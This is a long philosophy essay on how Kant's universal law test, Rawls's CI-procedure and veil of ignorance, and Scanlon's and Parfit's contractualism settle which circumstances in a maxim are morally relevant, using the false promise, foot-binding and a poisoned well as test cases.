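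Singer's charge is only partly right. A lender who believes he is making a loan cannot decide whether to give the money away, because the borrower has hidden that choice from him. Anyone can establish this without first judging the lie wrong. The same goes for drunkenness, which visibly weakens a person's ability to act on reasons. But Kant's list also includes avarice, servility and malice. To call someone avaricious instead of thrifty, one must already think that they care too much about money, which is a moral judgement.

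Timmons answers the first charge by denying that the universal law test was meant to work on morally neutral maxims. Kant's own examples, such as the false promise, already contain descriptions that suggest something is wrong. These descriptions create only a presumption, so someone can know that lying is generally wrong and still be unsure whether a particular lie is. Timmons thinks the test helps when people are tempted to make an exception for themselves and when relevant features support opposite conclusions.

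His answer is convincing for cases of temptation. Kant observed that people tend to "quibble" with strict duties and adapt them to their wishes. The van buyer who ignores her bank's letters knows that she should not deceive a lender, but she has persuaded herself that her case is different. Asking what would happen if everyone who was unlikely to get the money promised to repay a loan may show her that she wants the lender to trust her on terms she could not extend to everyone. She already had the concept of deception, and the test makes it harder for her to excuse herself.

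The answer is much weaker when duties conflict. The father knows that he would be deceiving the lender and that his child needs treatment. On the practical reading, the test makes his decision depend on how common the disease is. Timmons could tell him to use the test as an impartial point of view, setting aside his own wishes and considering how the lie affects everyone's rational agency. Then neither the number of sick children nor universalisation decides the matter. The father is comparing what the lie would do to the lender with what going untreated would do to his child, as the Humanity formula already required. Timmons accepts that a relevant feature such as lying is not always decisive, but he gives the father no rule for weighing the lie against a life.

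## Constructivist proposals from Silber and Rawls

Timmons and Herman decide which features belong in a maxim before anyone tests it. John Silber and John Rawls tried to make the test itself select those features. They proposed that people who reason in a well-designed way will attend to the right circumstances, so nobody has to list those circumstances first. O'Neill's constructivism has a similar aim, but her agents may use whatever they know about themselves, whereas Rawls requires his to ignore some of it.

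### Silber's procedural formalism

Hegel and many later critics complained that Kant's rule is purely formal and therefore empty, because "act on a universal law" does not say which laws to adopt. In "Procedural Formalism in Kant's Ethics" (1974), the American philosopher John Silber answered that Kant meant the form of an activity, the way a person should go about judging, rather than the logical form of a principle, as the critics had assumed. The rules of a fair trial are formal in this sense. They do not mention any defendant, but a court that follows them can reach a verdict on a particular defendant once it has heard the evidence.

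Silber connected this procedure with three maxims of ordinary human understanding that Kant lists in the *Critique of Judgment*: to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and to think consistently. The second maxim bears most directly on relevance. A borrower tempted to make a false promise has to imagine being the lender, who may need the money to pay her rent. His intention not to repay matters a great deal to her, unlike his great-grandmother's birthplace. He learns which circumstances are relevant by asking what would make a difference to the people his act affects.

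Putting oneself in another's place is good advice, but it depends on how well people imagine. When the mother who binds her daughter's feet puts herself in the girl's place, she keeps her own description of the situation, so she imagines a child who will one day be glad of the binding, as she was herself.

*Is the Kantian Universalization Demand a Sufficient Procedure* rejects Silber's view that universalisation is enough to determine the content of morality. It argues that this view conflicts with Kant's final position in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which relies heavily on the Humanity formula. Silber's procedure also seems to need something like that formula, since someone who tries to think from everyone's standpoint has to know who counts as "everyone".

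### Rawls's four steps

Rawls set out his version of Kant's test in *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000). He calls it the "CI-procedure", and it has four steps:

1. The agent states a maxim in the form "I am to do X in circumstances C in order to bring ...", with a final clause for exceptions, "unless Z".
2. The agent generalises the maxim into a precept for everyone.
3. The agent turns the precept into a law of nature, as if instinct made everyone in circumstances C do X.
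4. The agent adds this law to the existing laws of nature and works out what the world would be like once its effects had settled down.

Rawls calls the result an "adjusted social world". The agent may act on the maxim only if they can intend to act on it as a member of that world and can will the world itself. These two conditions correspond to Kant's tests for contradiction in conception and contradiction in the will.

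Rawls also stipulates that everyone in the adjusted world knows the new law, and that the law has always held. The second stipulation stops a liar from arguing that he could profit before people stopped believing such promises. In the false promise example, the new law is that everyone who is short of money *tries* to make a false promise, but nobody succeeds, because nobody believes them. Rawls holds that a rational person cannot plan to do what they know they cannot do, so the borrower cannot intend to act on his maxim in that world.

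The maxim at the first step has to be sincere and rational. It is sincere if it gives the agent's actual reasons, as someone who understood their own motives would truthfully describe them. It is rational if it makes sense given the agent's desires, abilities, options and reasonable beliefs. The sincerity requirement excludes John Doe's name for the reason O'Neill and Allison gave. The rationality requirement also prevents the woman buying a van from putting the honest borrower's maxim through the procedure. She has stopped opening letters from her bank, so her belief that she will be able to repay the loan is unreasonable.

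Neither demand settles which circumstances to write into C. Rawls says the procedure applies to maxims people have reached in view of "what they regard as the relevant features of their circumstances". At the first step, then, he lets the agent judge which features are relevant, much as O'Neill does.

The clause "unless Z" raises a similar difficulty. Millgram argues that people often need others to make exceptions that nobody has written into a policy. He once had to carry his bags up to a friend's flat in Milan, but there was nowhere to stop on the street, and the guard at the building's car park would admit only cars with permits. Millgram thinks that human plans depend on such exceptions as much as on help from others. He concludes that nobody can will a world in which everyone acts only on exceptionless policies, and that Kant's test therefore fails when applied to itself. A Kantian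 can reply that the guard merely had a bad policy, and should have added "unless someone is unloading bags". But then somebody has to foresee which exceptions matter, and Dancy objected that this process has no obvious stopping point.

### True human needs and two limits on information

Rawls addresses relevance more fully at the fourth step. A problem in Kant's argument against indifference led him there. Kant says that the prosperous man cannot will a world without help, because he will sometimes want help himself. But in a world where everyone helps, he will sometimes badly want not to help. Every moral rule frustrates somebody's wishes at some point, so if frustrating a wish were enough to make a maxim fail, a maxim of mutual aid would fail too.

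Rawls suggests two repairs. The first, which he describes as an addition to Kant's account, gives the agent something definite to will. Kant sometimes speaks of "true human needs", and Rawls takes these to include food, drink, rest, education and culture, and whatever people need to develop their conscience and powers of reasoning. He supposes these needs are roughly the same for everyone. An agent then compares whole social worlds by how well they meet these needs, and a world of mutual aid does better than a world of indifference.

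The second repair limits what the agent may know. Rawls thinks Kant may have assumed such limits himself, and they are needed to answer an objection from Sidgwick. Sidgwick imagined a strong, independent man who dislikes owing favours and calculates that people like him would gain more from general indifference than from general kindness. Such a man could will a world without help. Rawls replies that the man is using information he should not have. When deciding whether they can will the adjusted world, agents must ignore the particular features of persons, including themselves, and the specific content of anyone's final ends. They must also reason as if they did not know what place they would occupy in that world.

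Rawls gives the example of a society of nobles and serfs. A noble might adopt the maxim of helping other nobles in need. He can intend to act on it in the adjusted world, and he can also will that world if he knows he will be a noble there. But under Rawls's limits he does not know this, so he cannot will that world, because he might be a serf whom nobody helps.

### Names, birthdays and wheelchairs

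Rawls does not discuss a liar who uses his birthday as an excuse, but there are two ways to apply his limits to the maxim "When I am short of money and was born on 29 February, I will falsely promise to repay a loan", and they give different results.

One way is to remove every personal detail from the maxim. Removing the birthday leaves an ordinary false promise, which fails. John Doe's name is removed in the same way. This method is simple and gives the right verdict, but it removes too much. Suppose a woman's maxim is "When I use a wheelchair, park in the bay beside the entrance, to get into the building". Without the wheelchair, her maxim is to park beside the entrance to get into the building. If everyone did that, the bay would nearly always be full and she could not get in, so an innocent maxim fails.

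The other way is to leave the details in the maxim and hide from the reasoner whether they are true of her. Without knowing whether she can walk, she compares a world with a bay reserved for wheelchair users to one without it. Reserving the bay means that most people walk a few metres further, while not reserving it means that some people cannot get to their jobs or classes. She can easily will the world with the reserved bay, and her disability stays in the maxim as a relevant circumstance even though it is personal.

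This second method fits Rawls's wording better, since his limits apply to the reasoner at the fourth step, but it is less decisive about the liar. A reasoner who does not know his birthday has one chance in 1,461 of being born on 29 February, and otherwise he helps to cover the losses that those borrowers cause. He has no reason to want the exemption or to prefer that date to 3 March. But Kant asks whether he *can* will the world, and the losses are so small that they hardly threaten anyone's true needs. A Kantian would have to add a further, sensible rule that people should not will an exemption for which they can give no reason.

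The wheelchair differs from the birthday here because it is connected with a human need. Rawls therefore still needs a list, but he has replaced a long list of circumstances with a short list of needs, from which people can work out which circumstances matter. This is progress because the short list is much easier to write and defend. The proposal is unfinished, however, because Rawls says it requires an account of these needs but does not give one.

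The method also brings in circumstances that an honest agent has left out of his maxim. The indifferent pumper's maxim was to do his usual job for his wages, and it passed the earlier test because poisoned wells are rare. In Rawls's fourth step, he compares a world in which workers carry on when they know the water is poisoned with one in which they stop, without knowing whether he will be at the pump or at the tap. On the rare days when the water is poisoned, stopping costs somebody a day's wages and carrying on kills a household. Both losses occur only on those days, so the rarity of poisoned wells no longer lets his maxim pass.

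The mother can make a similar comparison. If every other family in town binds its daughters' feet, an unbound girl may not find a husband, but if no family does, the girls can marry and still walk normally. Chinese reformers in the late nineteenth century reasoned in much this way, and founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The mother cannot appeal to her own taste for small feet, because that is one of the specific ends she has to ignore.

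Rawls's procedure only partly helps the father who lies to pay for his child's treatment. If he does not know whether he will be the parent, the lender or the child, he can compare the lender's money with the child's health, and that comparison does not depend on how many other children are sick. But his maxim must also meet Rawls's first condition, and whether it does still depends on how common the disease is. The procedure also suggests that the better world is one where people openly help to pay for treatment, but this is of little use to a father whose world is not like that.

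### The veil of ignorance

Rawls had already used limits like these in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose for the basic institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", a situation he calls the "original position". They do not know their class, intelligence or strength, their conception of a good life, or any peculiarities of their psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they keep general knowledge of psychology, economics and the other sciences, and know that they have certain fundamental interests in common.

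Rawls hides these facts because he thinks they are morally arbitrary. Nobody deserves to be born rich or clever, so nobody should be able to shape the principles to suit people who are. The veil filters out these circumstances, so a landowner cannot propose a principle that favours landowners, just as the noble cannot will a world in which people help only nobles. However, the veil is for choosing the principles of a whole society, so it does not directly test one person's plan to borrow money.

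In his 1980 Dewey Lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls presented this theory as one Kantian form of constructivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* notes that his statement of it there implies that certain facts get their normative status only from principles, which come from a more fundamental procedure. No fact counts as a reason for or against an institution until someone has constructed the principles.

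The later *Lectures* give slavery as an example. The fact that slavery allows some people to demean and abuse others is relevant to whether it is unjust, but when it arose and whether it is economically efficient are not. Rawls says that "facts are simply facts" until we have a framework of reasoning for identifying the ones that count. On his account, constructivists construct the principles that make the cruelty of slavery a reason to condemn it, but they do not invent the cruelty itself.

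### Deciding what to hide

The main objection is that someone has to choose which facts the veil hides, and this choice is already a judgement of relevance, which the veil then reproduces. Rawls hides a person's class because he thinks class ought not to affect the principles of justice. If he had thought that nobles deserved more, he would have let people know their rank.

The economist John Harsanyi's work shows how much the result depends on what the people choosing may assume. In the 1950s, before Rawls published his theory, Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it, but he let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. He concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls does not let them assume any such probabilities, and argues that they would protect themselves against the worst position and put basic liberties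 first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people can either all live at a welfare level of 80 or enslave ten of them, who then live at 10 while the other 90 live at 100. Average welfare is 80 without slavery and 91 with it, so Harsanyi's reasoner chooses slavery, while Rawls's does not. Although both veils hide everyone's identity, the efficiency of slavery is relevant only behind Harsanyi's.

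Rawls also adjusts his own procedure in places. The people in the original position normally care only about their own prospects, but *Rawls: Construction and Justification* (Bird-Pollan, 2009) mentions O'Neill's observation that he relaxes this assumption for future generations. Without some such change, they might see no reason to save anything for people born later. While developing the theory, however, Rawls set disability aside by assuming that everyone's physical needs fall within a normal range and postponing questions about special health care. People who know their needs will be normal have no reason of their own to insist on ramps, for example. Martha Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Rawls's approach leaves people with disabilities out when the basic principles are chosen.

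Rawls replies that a conception of persons determines what the veil of ignorance should hide. He regards people as free and equal because they can act from a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. People have these powers whatever their class or talents, so class and talents should not give anyone an advantage in choosing principles. Free people can also change their minds about what makes a life good, so the principles should not depend on anyone's current view. The veil leaves general facts about economics visible because they favour nobody and people need them to predict how a principle would work.

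The procedure does not produce this conception of persons. Rawls says that "not everything can be constructed", because every construction needs materials. Philosophers construct the content of morality, which is the particular precepts that pass the procedure. They lay out the procedure by studying how Kant reasons in his examples. They draw the conception of persons from moral experience and from what people must be like to use the procedure at all.

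This reply still requires a prior judgement of relevance, but it makes that judgement general and open to argument. That is a better starting point than deciding separately whether each birthday or surname is relevant. It also brings Rawls closer to Timmons than Rawls's own account of Kant's formulas suggests. Rawls says that the Humanity formula adds nothing to the content the four steps produce, and only has us view the procedure from the perspective of the people affected. Yet his conception of persons as free and equal shapes those steps from the start, so respect for persons determines what is relevant on both accounts. Hill (2001) appeals to such ideas more directly in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*. He thinks the universal law formulas do not specify what people can reasonably will, and that a Kantian may draw on ideas of autonomy and humanity when applying them,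 though some problems will remain.

Other critics accept that a construction needs a basis but ask why anyone should accept Rawls's. David Brink's *Rawlsian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1987) points out that Rawls's picture of a well-ordered society already depends on his ideal of the person, so it cannot independently support that ideal. Bird-Pollan argues that Rawls gives up Kant's attempt to prove that reason commits us to respecting one another, and so has no argument against an egoist who cares only about means to her own ends. Similarly, a noble who denies that serfs are his equals will see no reason to choose principles as if he did not know his rank.

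Even people who accept the conception can misjudge what it excludes. Kant thought a just constitution must be one the people could agree to, but he also classed women as "passive citizens" without a vote. Hill is surely right that this provision would fail if men and women considered it from a "genderless point of view". Kant had the idea of an agreement among rational beings but did not see that it required him to disregard people's sex.

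Rawls considers a related objection, that constructivism is just intuitionism, the view that people directly grasp moral truths that hold independently of their reasoning. The objection arises because constructivists revise their procedure when its results conflict with what they believe on reflection. Rawls answers that intuitionists think a procedure is correct because it usually leads to the right answer, while constructivists think an answer is right because it comes from the correct procedure. This is a real difference about what makes judgements true, but it is less help in finding out whether a disputed feature is relevant, because in a hard case someone may be unsure whether to revise her judgement or the procedure.

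### Where judgement is still needed

Rawls calls it a "serious misconception" to treat the four steps as an algorithm that yields correct answers more or less mechanically, and he doubts that they can generate a complete moral doctrine. They presuppose what he calls moral sensibility, for which he refers readers to Herman. A person must already see that wanting to make a deceitful promise raises a moral question, or they will never begin the first step. The fourth step also requires judgement, because they must imagine a whole society and pick out the features that bear on people's needs.

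People also have to apply the principles after choosing them, and by then they can see the facts that the veil hid. Charles Mills objects that the veil conceals the history of racial injustice, which people must know to repair that injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* replies that the original position is meant to find principles for assessing both just and unjust societies. People who apply those principles to an actual society may consider its history. This answers the charge that Rawls's theory must ignore race altogether. But the veil does not help a court decide which parts of that history bear on a particular claim for compensation, because it is lifted before the court considers the claim.

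Rawls expects conscientious people to reach roughly the same verdicts only if they start from roughly the same beliefs and information. Two people may set aside everything he asks them to ignore and still disagree about how many defaults a loan market can survive. They will then disagree about whether a maxim of false promising defeats itself, because only one of them thinks the liar would still get his money.

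## Contractualist proposals from Scanlon and Parfit

Rawls stops people from favouring themselves by hiding from them who they are, whereas the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon lets them know and considers what each person could object to. Scanlon's theory is a form of contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could accept or that no one could reasonably reject. The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar theory by fixing problems in Kant's formula. Both theories judge an act by the principles that would permit it, regardless of the principle the agent had in mind. Even if the indifferent pumper leaves the poison out of his maxim, the household can object to any principle that lets workers pump water they know to be poisoned.

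In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) compares his principles to universalised maxims. Each is a claim that certain considerations are a good enough reason for anyone to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A contractualist therefore still has to decide which circumstances a principle should mention.

### Scanlon's formula and generic reasons

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon considers what principles for regulating everyone's behaviour people could all agree to if they knew the facts and no one forced them. In the formula that Adams (2001) quotes, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for such an agreement. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes a further condition, that the people who might reject a principle also want to find principles that others could not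 reasonably reject. A cheat who cares only about his own profit therefore cannot veto a rule against cheating.

People can reject a principle only because of what living under it would do to someone's life. Since they cannot know everyone it will affect, they consider what Scanlon calls generic reasons, the reasons anyone would have in a certain position, such as a lender's or a borrower's. Lenders generally need their money back, so any lender has a generic reason to object to a principle that permits false promises. The objection holds even if a particular lender is too rich to notice the loss.

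Generic reasons also cover the effects of everyone following a principle. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and give White many more. He thought Scanlon's theory required the gift, because White has more to lose. Scanlon replies that a principle entitling White to the organ would also entitle the next person who needed it more to take it from White. Nobody could count on keeping an organ, so White has less reason to want this principle than it first seems. Scanlon thinks White's reason is too weak to justify rejecting a principle that lets Grey refuse, though he allows that others may disagree.

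On this view, a circumstance belongs in a principle if including it changes who could reasonably reject that principle. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces a principle that covers the false promise. It forbids people to get what they want from someone by promising something in return that they do not intend to give, when they can foresee that the other person will lose significantly. If we added an exemption for anyone born on 29 February, a lender who met such a borrower would lose just as much, and the borrower would have no better reason to want the money than anyone else who is short of it. The lender could still object, so the birthday does not belong in the principle. Wheelchair use does belong in a rule about parking, because a woman who uses a wheelchair could reasonably reject a rule that keeps everybody out of the bay by the entrance, but not one that makes an exception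 for her.

The 29 February maxim passed Kant's test because few people would act on it. Scanlon agrees with Kant that permission to make lying promises would undermine itself if everyone knew of it. But he thinks that to decide whether such promises are wrong, we also have to ask whether anyone would have sufficient reason to reject the permission, given this effect.

Scanlon's theory also distinguishes the fisher who stays at home from the tennis player. He thinks "What if everybody did that?" is a fair objection only when other people are holding back because they recognise the need for a shared rule. The other fishers give up their time because they have agreed to clean the lake, and the one at home enjoys the result. Nobody stays away from the tennis courts on Sunday morning for the sake of the other players. Scanlon gives the example of someone who drives through Harvard Square at 5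 a.m. every Wednesday. If everyone drove there then, there would be a traffic jam, but there is no problem if everyone regards convenience as a good enough reason to do it.

### The principle of fidelity, clause by clause

*What We Owe to Each Other* also contains a principle of fidelity, which specifies when an assurance binds the person who gives it. For the woman who borrows money to buy a van, its conditions are roughly these:

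1. She freely and deliberately leads the lender to expect repayment unless he lets her off.
2. She knows that he wants to be sure of it.
3. She is trying to make him sure, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
4. He knows all this about her.
5. She means him to know it, and knows that he does.
6. He knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, she must repay unless he releases her or she has some special justification. Scanlon's basic argument is that people have strong reasons to want to give and rely on assurances. The woman cannot complain much about being bound, because she could have avoided it by not giving the assurance.

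This argument explains why the assurance must be voluntary. Someone who promises money to a robber with a gun had no acceptable way to avoid promising, so she could reject a principle that bound her. Dancy classed the absence of force as an enabler, and Scanlon's account gives a reason why it is one. A hostage, however, might wish that she could bind herself to pay later, since her captor might then let her go. But a principle that made such promises binding would make kidnapping more profitable, and everyone has a reason to object to that.

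The assurance must also be intentional, because otherwise people with regular habits would be obliged to keep them up. Kant's neighbours in Königsberg reportedly set their clocks by his afternoon walk, but he could have rejected a principle that obliged him to go out in bad weather just because they expected him to. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick wrote that a man who says he will abstain from alcohol for a year, and then has a drink, is at worst inconsistent, but that he is untrustworthy if he pledged to abstain.

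The second condition, that the other person wants the assurance, excludes threats. If a man vows to burn down his neighbour's barn, the neighbour could reject a principle that required the man to keep his word.

The knowledge conditions protect people from obligations they could not have noticed. Suppose a builder tells his wife that he will mend the neighbours' roof on Monday, and one of the neighbours overhears and sends another builder away. The first builder could object to being bound, because he did not know that anyone was relying on him and had no chance to warn them. It is harder to find an objection that requires the sixth condition. Scanlon drops most of these conditions when he restates the principle in 2025. He requires only good reason to believe that the other person wants the assurance and may rely on it. He also requires that the promised act be permissible as far as the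 promiser can tell, which protects anyone the act might harm.

Both sides want the lender to be able to release the borrower. The borrower could object to a principle that made her repay a lender who would rather she kept the money, and the lender could object to one that stopped him from being generous. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, notes that we think only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If the borrower could release herself, her assurance would be worthless to the lender.

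Liberman (2020) objects that people sometimes do not expect others to keep their promises. Suppose a woman lends money to her brother, who promises to repay her but has never repaid anyone. His promise seems to bind him, but the principle of fidelity does not cover it because she does not expect him to keep it. Scanlon's method offers a way to amend the principle, since she could object to one that released her brother just because he had disappointed her so often.

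Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, raises a different objection, that the account is circular. If Ann promises to mow Bob's lawn, she is obliged to do it because he expects it, but he expects it because she is obliged. One way to avoid the circularity is to let Bob's expectation start from other evidence. If he knows that Ann rarely says things she does not mean, he already has a reason to expect her to mow the lawn, and her obligation can then add to his confidence.

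### How detailed a principle may become

Anyone in an unusual situation has a reason to want a principle that mentions it, and accommodating all these people would make principles more and more detailed. But *What We Owe to Each Other* points out that more detailed principles leave people less certain of what they can expect and require them to find out more about one another. Under the principle of fidelity, a lender mainly needs to know that the borrower has promised. If promises did not bind parents of sick children, the lender would have to ask about every borrower's family. Lenders would object to the work, and honest parents would object to showing strangers their children's medical records.

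These objections give contractualists a reason to stop adding exceptions, which Dancy thought generalists lacked, but they do not fix an exact stopping point. Scanlon considers when someone may break a promise to help a third party. A person in desperate need could reasonably reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. It would also be reasonable to reject a principle that let people break a promise whenever someone else would gain more than the promisee lost, because assurances would then become meaningless. Between these extremes, Scanlon doubts that anyone can specify in advance how serious the need must be.

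Scanlon therefore calls most principles "schemas", because they specify the kinds of reason that may justify an exception but not when those reasons are strong enough. He compares them to Ross's duties, which other duties can outweigh. But while Ross would have us judge whether the duty to keep a promise is more pressing than the duty to help, Scanlon would have us judge whether people could reasonably reject a principle containing the exception, given how far it would weaken everyone's ability to rely on promises.

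The father who lies to a lender to pay for his child's treatment is seeking an exception of this kind. His child's need is a strong reason for it, and the lender can object to bearing the cost. The frequency of the disease still matters, because an exception that many families could use would damage lending more than a rare one, but it no longer settles the verdict by itself. This improves on the practical reading of Kant's test, although the father has to weigh these considerations himself.

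*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) raises a problem for principles at any level of detail. If a principle covers only the cases in which the underlying reasons apply, it seems redundant, because those reasons already explain the verdicts. If it covers more cases, it seems to overgeneralise. The paper argues that contractualism has this second difficulty because generic reasons hold in only some of the cases a principle covers. Suppose you promise to water a friend's plants while he is away, but he has lost interest in them and would not care if they died. Scanlon can answer that people want to be able to rely on promises without someone reassessing their interests each time. That is a good reason to have a general principle, but it does not fully explain why breaking this promise would wrong this friend.

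### Parfit's egoist and "such acts"

Parfit (2002) gave his version of the theory in his Tanner Lectures and developed it in *On What Matters* (2011). He begins with an egoist whose only maxim is "Do whatever would be best for me". The egoist cannot rationally will that everyone adopt this maxim, because other people's egoism would harm him. Kant's formula therefore implies that he acts wrongly whenever he acts on it. But when he pays his debts to protect his reputation, or saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward, he acts on the maxim without acting wrongly.

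Parfit calls such maxims "mixed", because acting on them is sometimes wrong and sometimes not. He thinks Kant's maxim "Never lie" is another example. Kant could not rationally will that nobody ever lie, even to a murderer looking for his victim, so Kant's formula implies that he acted wrongly whenever he told the truth because of this maxim. Parfit thinks Kant went wrong by confusing "not always" with "never".

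He also rejects the practical reading of Kant's test. Suppose a German civilian during the Second World War lies to the police to help Jews escape. The lie works because most people think it is wrong to lie to the police. If everyone thought such lies were permissible, the police would stop believing them, so the maxim fails the test in the same way as the false promise. The two maxims differ only in the purpose of the lie, and that difference does not affect the result of the test.

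Parfit makes two changes to Kant's formula. First, he drops maxims in the sense of policies and assesses what a person is intentionally doing, including what she means to achieve and the other relevant effects she foresees. The egoist is intentionally repaying a debt, so his act is not wrong, although it has no moral worth. The indifferent pumper foresees that the household will die, so the deaths are part of what we assess.

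The second change is to require that everyone, not just the agent, could will the principle. During segregation, a white hotel owner could will that all hotel owners exclude black people, since he would not be excluded himself. Rawls would have the owner choose without knowing his own race. Parfit lets him know it but asks whether everyone could rationally will the principle, which black travellers could not. His Kantian contractualist formula is that an act is wrong unless some principle permits such acts and everyone could rationally will that everyone accept that principle. In *Responses*, Parfit suggests that Kant did not see the difference between what each person could will and what all could will.

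The formula still depends on which acts count as "such acts". In an example that *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes from a chapter of *On What Matters*, a whimsical thief steals a wallet from a woman dressed in white who is eating strawberries and reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. He could will that everyone steal in exactly these circumstances, because they will almost never occur again. Requiring everyone's agreement helps here, since the woman has no reason to will a principle under which she loses her wallet. It does not help when a description leaves out what matters. If "such acts" are arm movements, everyone could accept a principle permitting them, and the formula would imply that the man who poisons a household by pumping has done nothing wrong.

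Parfit therefore requires a morally relevant description. For the theft, he suggests that the relevant facts may be that the thief is stealing from someone no richer than himself, merely for his own amusement. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* objects that this conflicts with Parfit's own rules. He forbids us to assume that an act is wrong when we decide what people could will, because the formula is supposed to explain why it is wrong. But if we must know which features are relevant before we use the formula, it cannot explain their relevance either. A reader commenting on the post suggests that Kantians could treat some judgements of relevance as basic, since they already assume that nobody is special.

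*Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker, 2021) offers a better answer. It defines a feature as relevant if the feature affects whether we have reason to will that something happen. When someone could receive a benefit, for example, it matters whether others need it more, but the person's race does not. We can make these judgements without first deciding which acts are right. However, the liar born on 29 February has a selfish reason to want people with his birthday to be exempt. To exclude the birthday, the definition has to be limited to reasons that people would have whoever they were, or to something like Scanlon's generic reasons.

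### Kantian replies to the egoist

Many Kantians reply that the universal law test is meant to assess maxims, not acts. Hoesch and Sticker agree that this removes the most obvious form of Parfit's objection, and they think his examples show why maxims matter. Parfit writes that there is no sense in which his egoist acts wrongly by taking some medicine. Hoesch and Sticker point out that the egoist would also take medicine for a cold when somebody else needed it to survive. This willingness is a fault even if nobody else ever needs the medicine. But people also want to know whether they may take the medicine, and they can't learn that from a verdict on their maxim.

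Pogge and the philosopher Sven Nyholm count an act as permissible if someone could do it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist could have paid his debts on an honest borrower's maxim, so paying them is permissible. But the thief could also have taken the wallet on the maxim about strawberries and Spinoza, so the theft would count as permissible too. Hoesch and Sticker rule this out by allowing only morally relevant features into a maxim, though they do not require a maxim to include all of them.

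This restriction seems to excuse the pumper, because "pump water to earn my wages" includes nothing irrelevant and omits the poison. Hoesch and Sticker's treatment of general maxims suggests a reply. If he means to pump no matter what, nobody could will his maxim as a universal law. If he means to pump as long as nothing else of value is at stake, his maxim does not cover a poisoned well. This second version resembles Holton's "that's it" clause and has the same drawback.

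Kahn (2020) argues in *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims* that recent replies to Parfit fail, as do recent attempts to show which maxims the formula makes obligatory. Kahn's own reply draws on *The Metaphysics of Morals* and uses the formula to assess particular acts, types of act and maxims. Distinguishing these lets someone say that the egoist's repayment is right while his maxim is wrong.

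It is still difficult to show that the egoist must repay, not merely that he may. Even if one maxim of keeping the money fails the test, he might keep it on another that passes, and the number of maxims he might have is unlimited. Kahn (2022), in *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations*, examines five ways of deriving obligations from Kant's universalisation formulas and rejects them all. Kahn concludes that we would have no obligations if those formulas were our only moral standard. A Kantian who thinks the egoist must repay therefore needs some further standard.

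### Whether "reasonable" assumes what it should explain

If "reasonable" means "fair" or "morally justified", Scanlon's formula is circular, because people would have to know what was right before deciding which principles they could reasonably reject. Scanlon replies that he means only what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. We can call someone unreasonable for ignoring clear evidence without criticising them morally. The moral content comes from the choice of considerations, which are everyone's personal reasons, with similar reasons counting equally. Scanlon accepts that these are moral conditions in a broad sense, but he does not let people appeal to the moral facts he wants to explain. Grey would therefore have to cite his interest in being able to rely on his organs rather than claim a right to them.

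This reply works for interests that everyone agrees are relevant, such as staying alive, but less well when people disagree about whether an interest is relevant. In Scanlon's Transmitter Room example, a technician is in great pain, and rescuers can help him only by interrupting a televised match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon originally compared people one at a time, weighing the technician's agony against only one viewer's disappointment. But the same method made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one. In *Responses*, Parfit imagines doctors who can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle favouring the one, because together they would lose 5,000 years.

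Scanlon now accepts that it was a mistake to exclude numbers. Suppose one stranger is stranded on one rock and several on another. The lone stranger's reason to want rescue counterbalances the equal reason of one of the others. Nothing counterbalances the reasons of the rest, so the lone stranger cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets a rescuer save the larger group. Scanlon extends the argument to show that the rescuer must save them. The number of people on each rock is therefore a relevant circumstance.

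Scanlon then needs another way to prevent the viewers' combined enjoyment from outweighing the technician's claim to be rescued. He argues that their enjoyment is relevant to when the company should schedule routine maintenance but not to whether it should rescue the technician, so a principle about rescue should leave out the size of the audience. He admits that he has no general account of when a consideration is relevant, and that the question is "broadly speaking a moral question". He thinks this is not circular as long as contractualism can answer the question itself, but allows that it may not always be able to.

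Parfit avoids the word "reasonable", but his formula depends on what people could rationally will, so he needs an account of their reasons. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* (2016) argues that this account conflicts with the formula. In some important cases, the formula forbids people to do what would be best for themselves or those close to them, but on Parfit's view they often have sufficient reason to do it. For example, the father may have sufficient reason to save his child by lying, even if the formula forbids the lie.

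Contractualists can at least criticise the mother for binding her daughter's feet without having to rely on the mother's own view of what matters. They can point to the girl's reasons for wanting the custom to end, much as one can under Rawls's procedure. Scanlon adds that when people need a new norm, they must make some effort to establish it as well as follow it privately. The Chinese reformers did this with their pledges.

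The mother may still insist that small feet are worth more to a girl than being able to walk. A contractualist can only answer that she is mistaken about her daughter's reasons. Scanlon does not think moral theory can go deeper than claims about reasons. He calls these claims the bedrock on which we must stand, then corrects himself to "the shifting sand".

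## Logical systems that write circumstances into the maxim

A programmer has to decide exactly what kind of thing the word "circumstance" stands for, though philosophers can use it less precisely. Singh made that decision in a Harvard undergraduate thesis on automating Kantian ethics, and a paper based on the thesis sets out the definitions and proofs.

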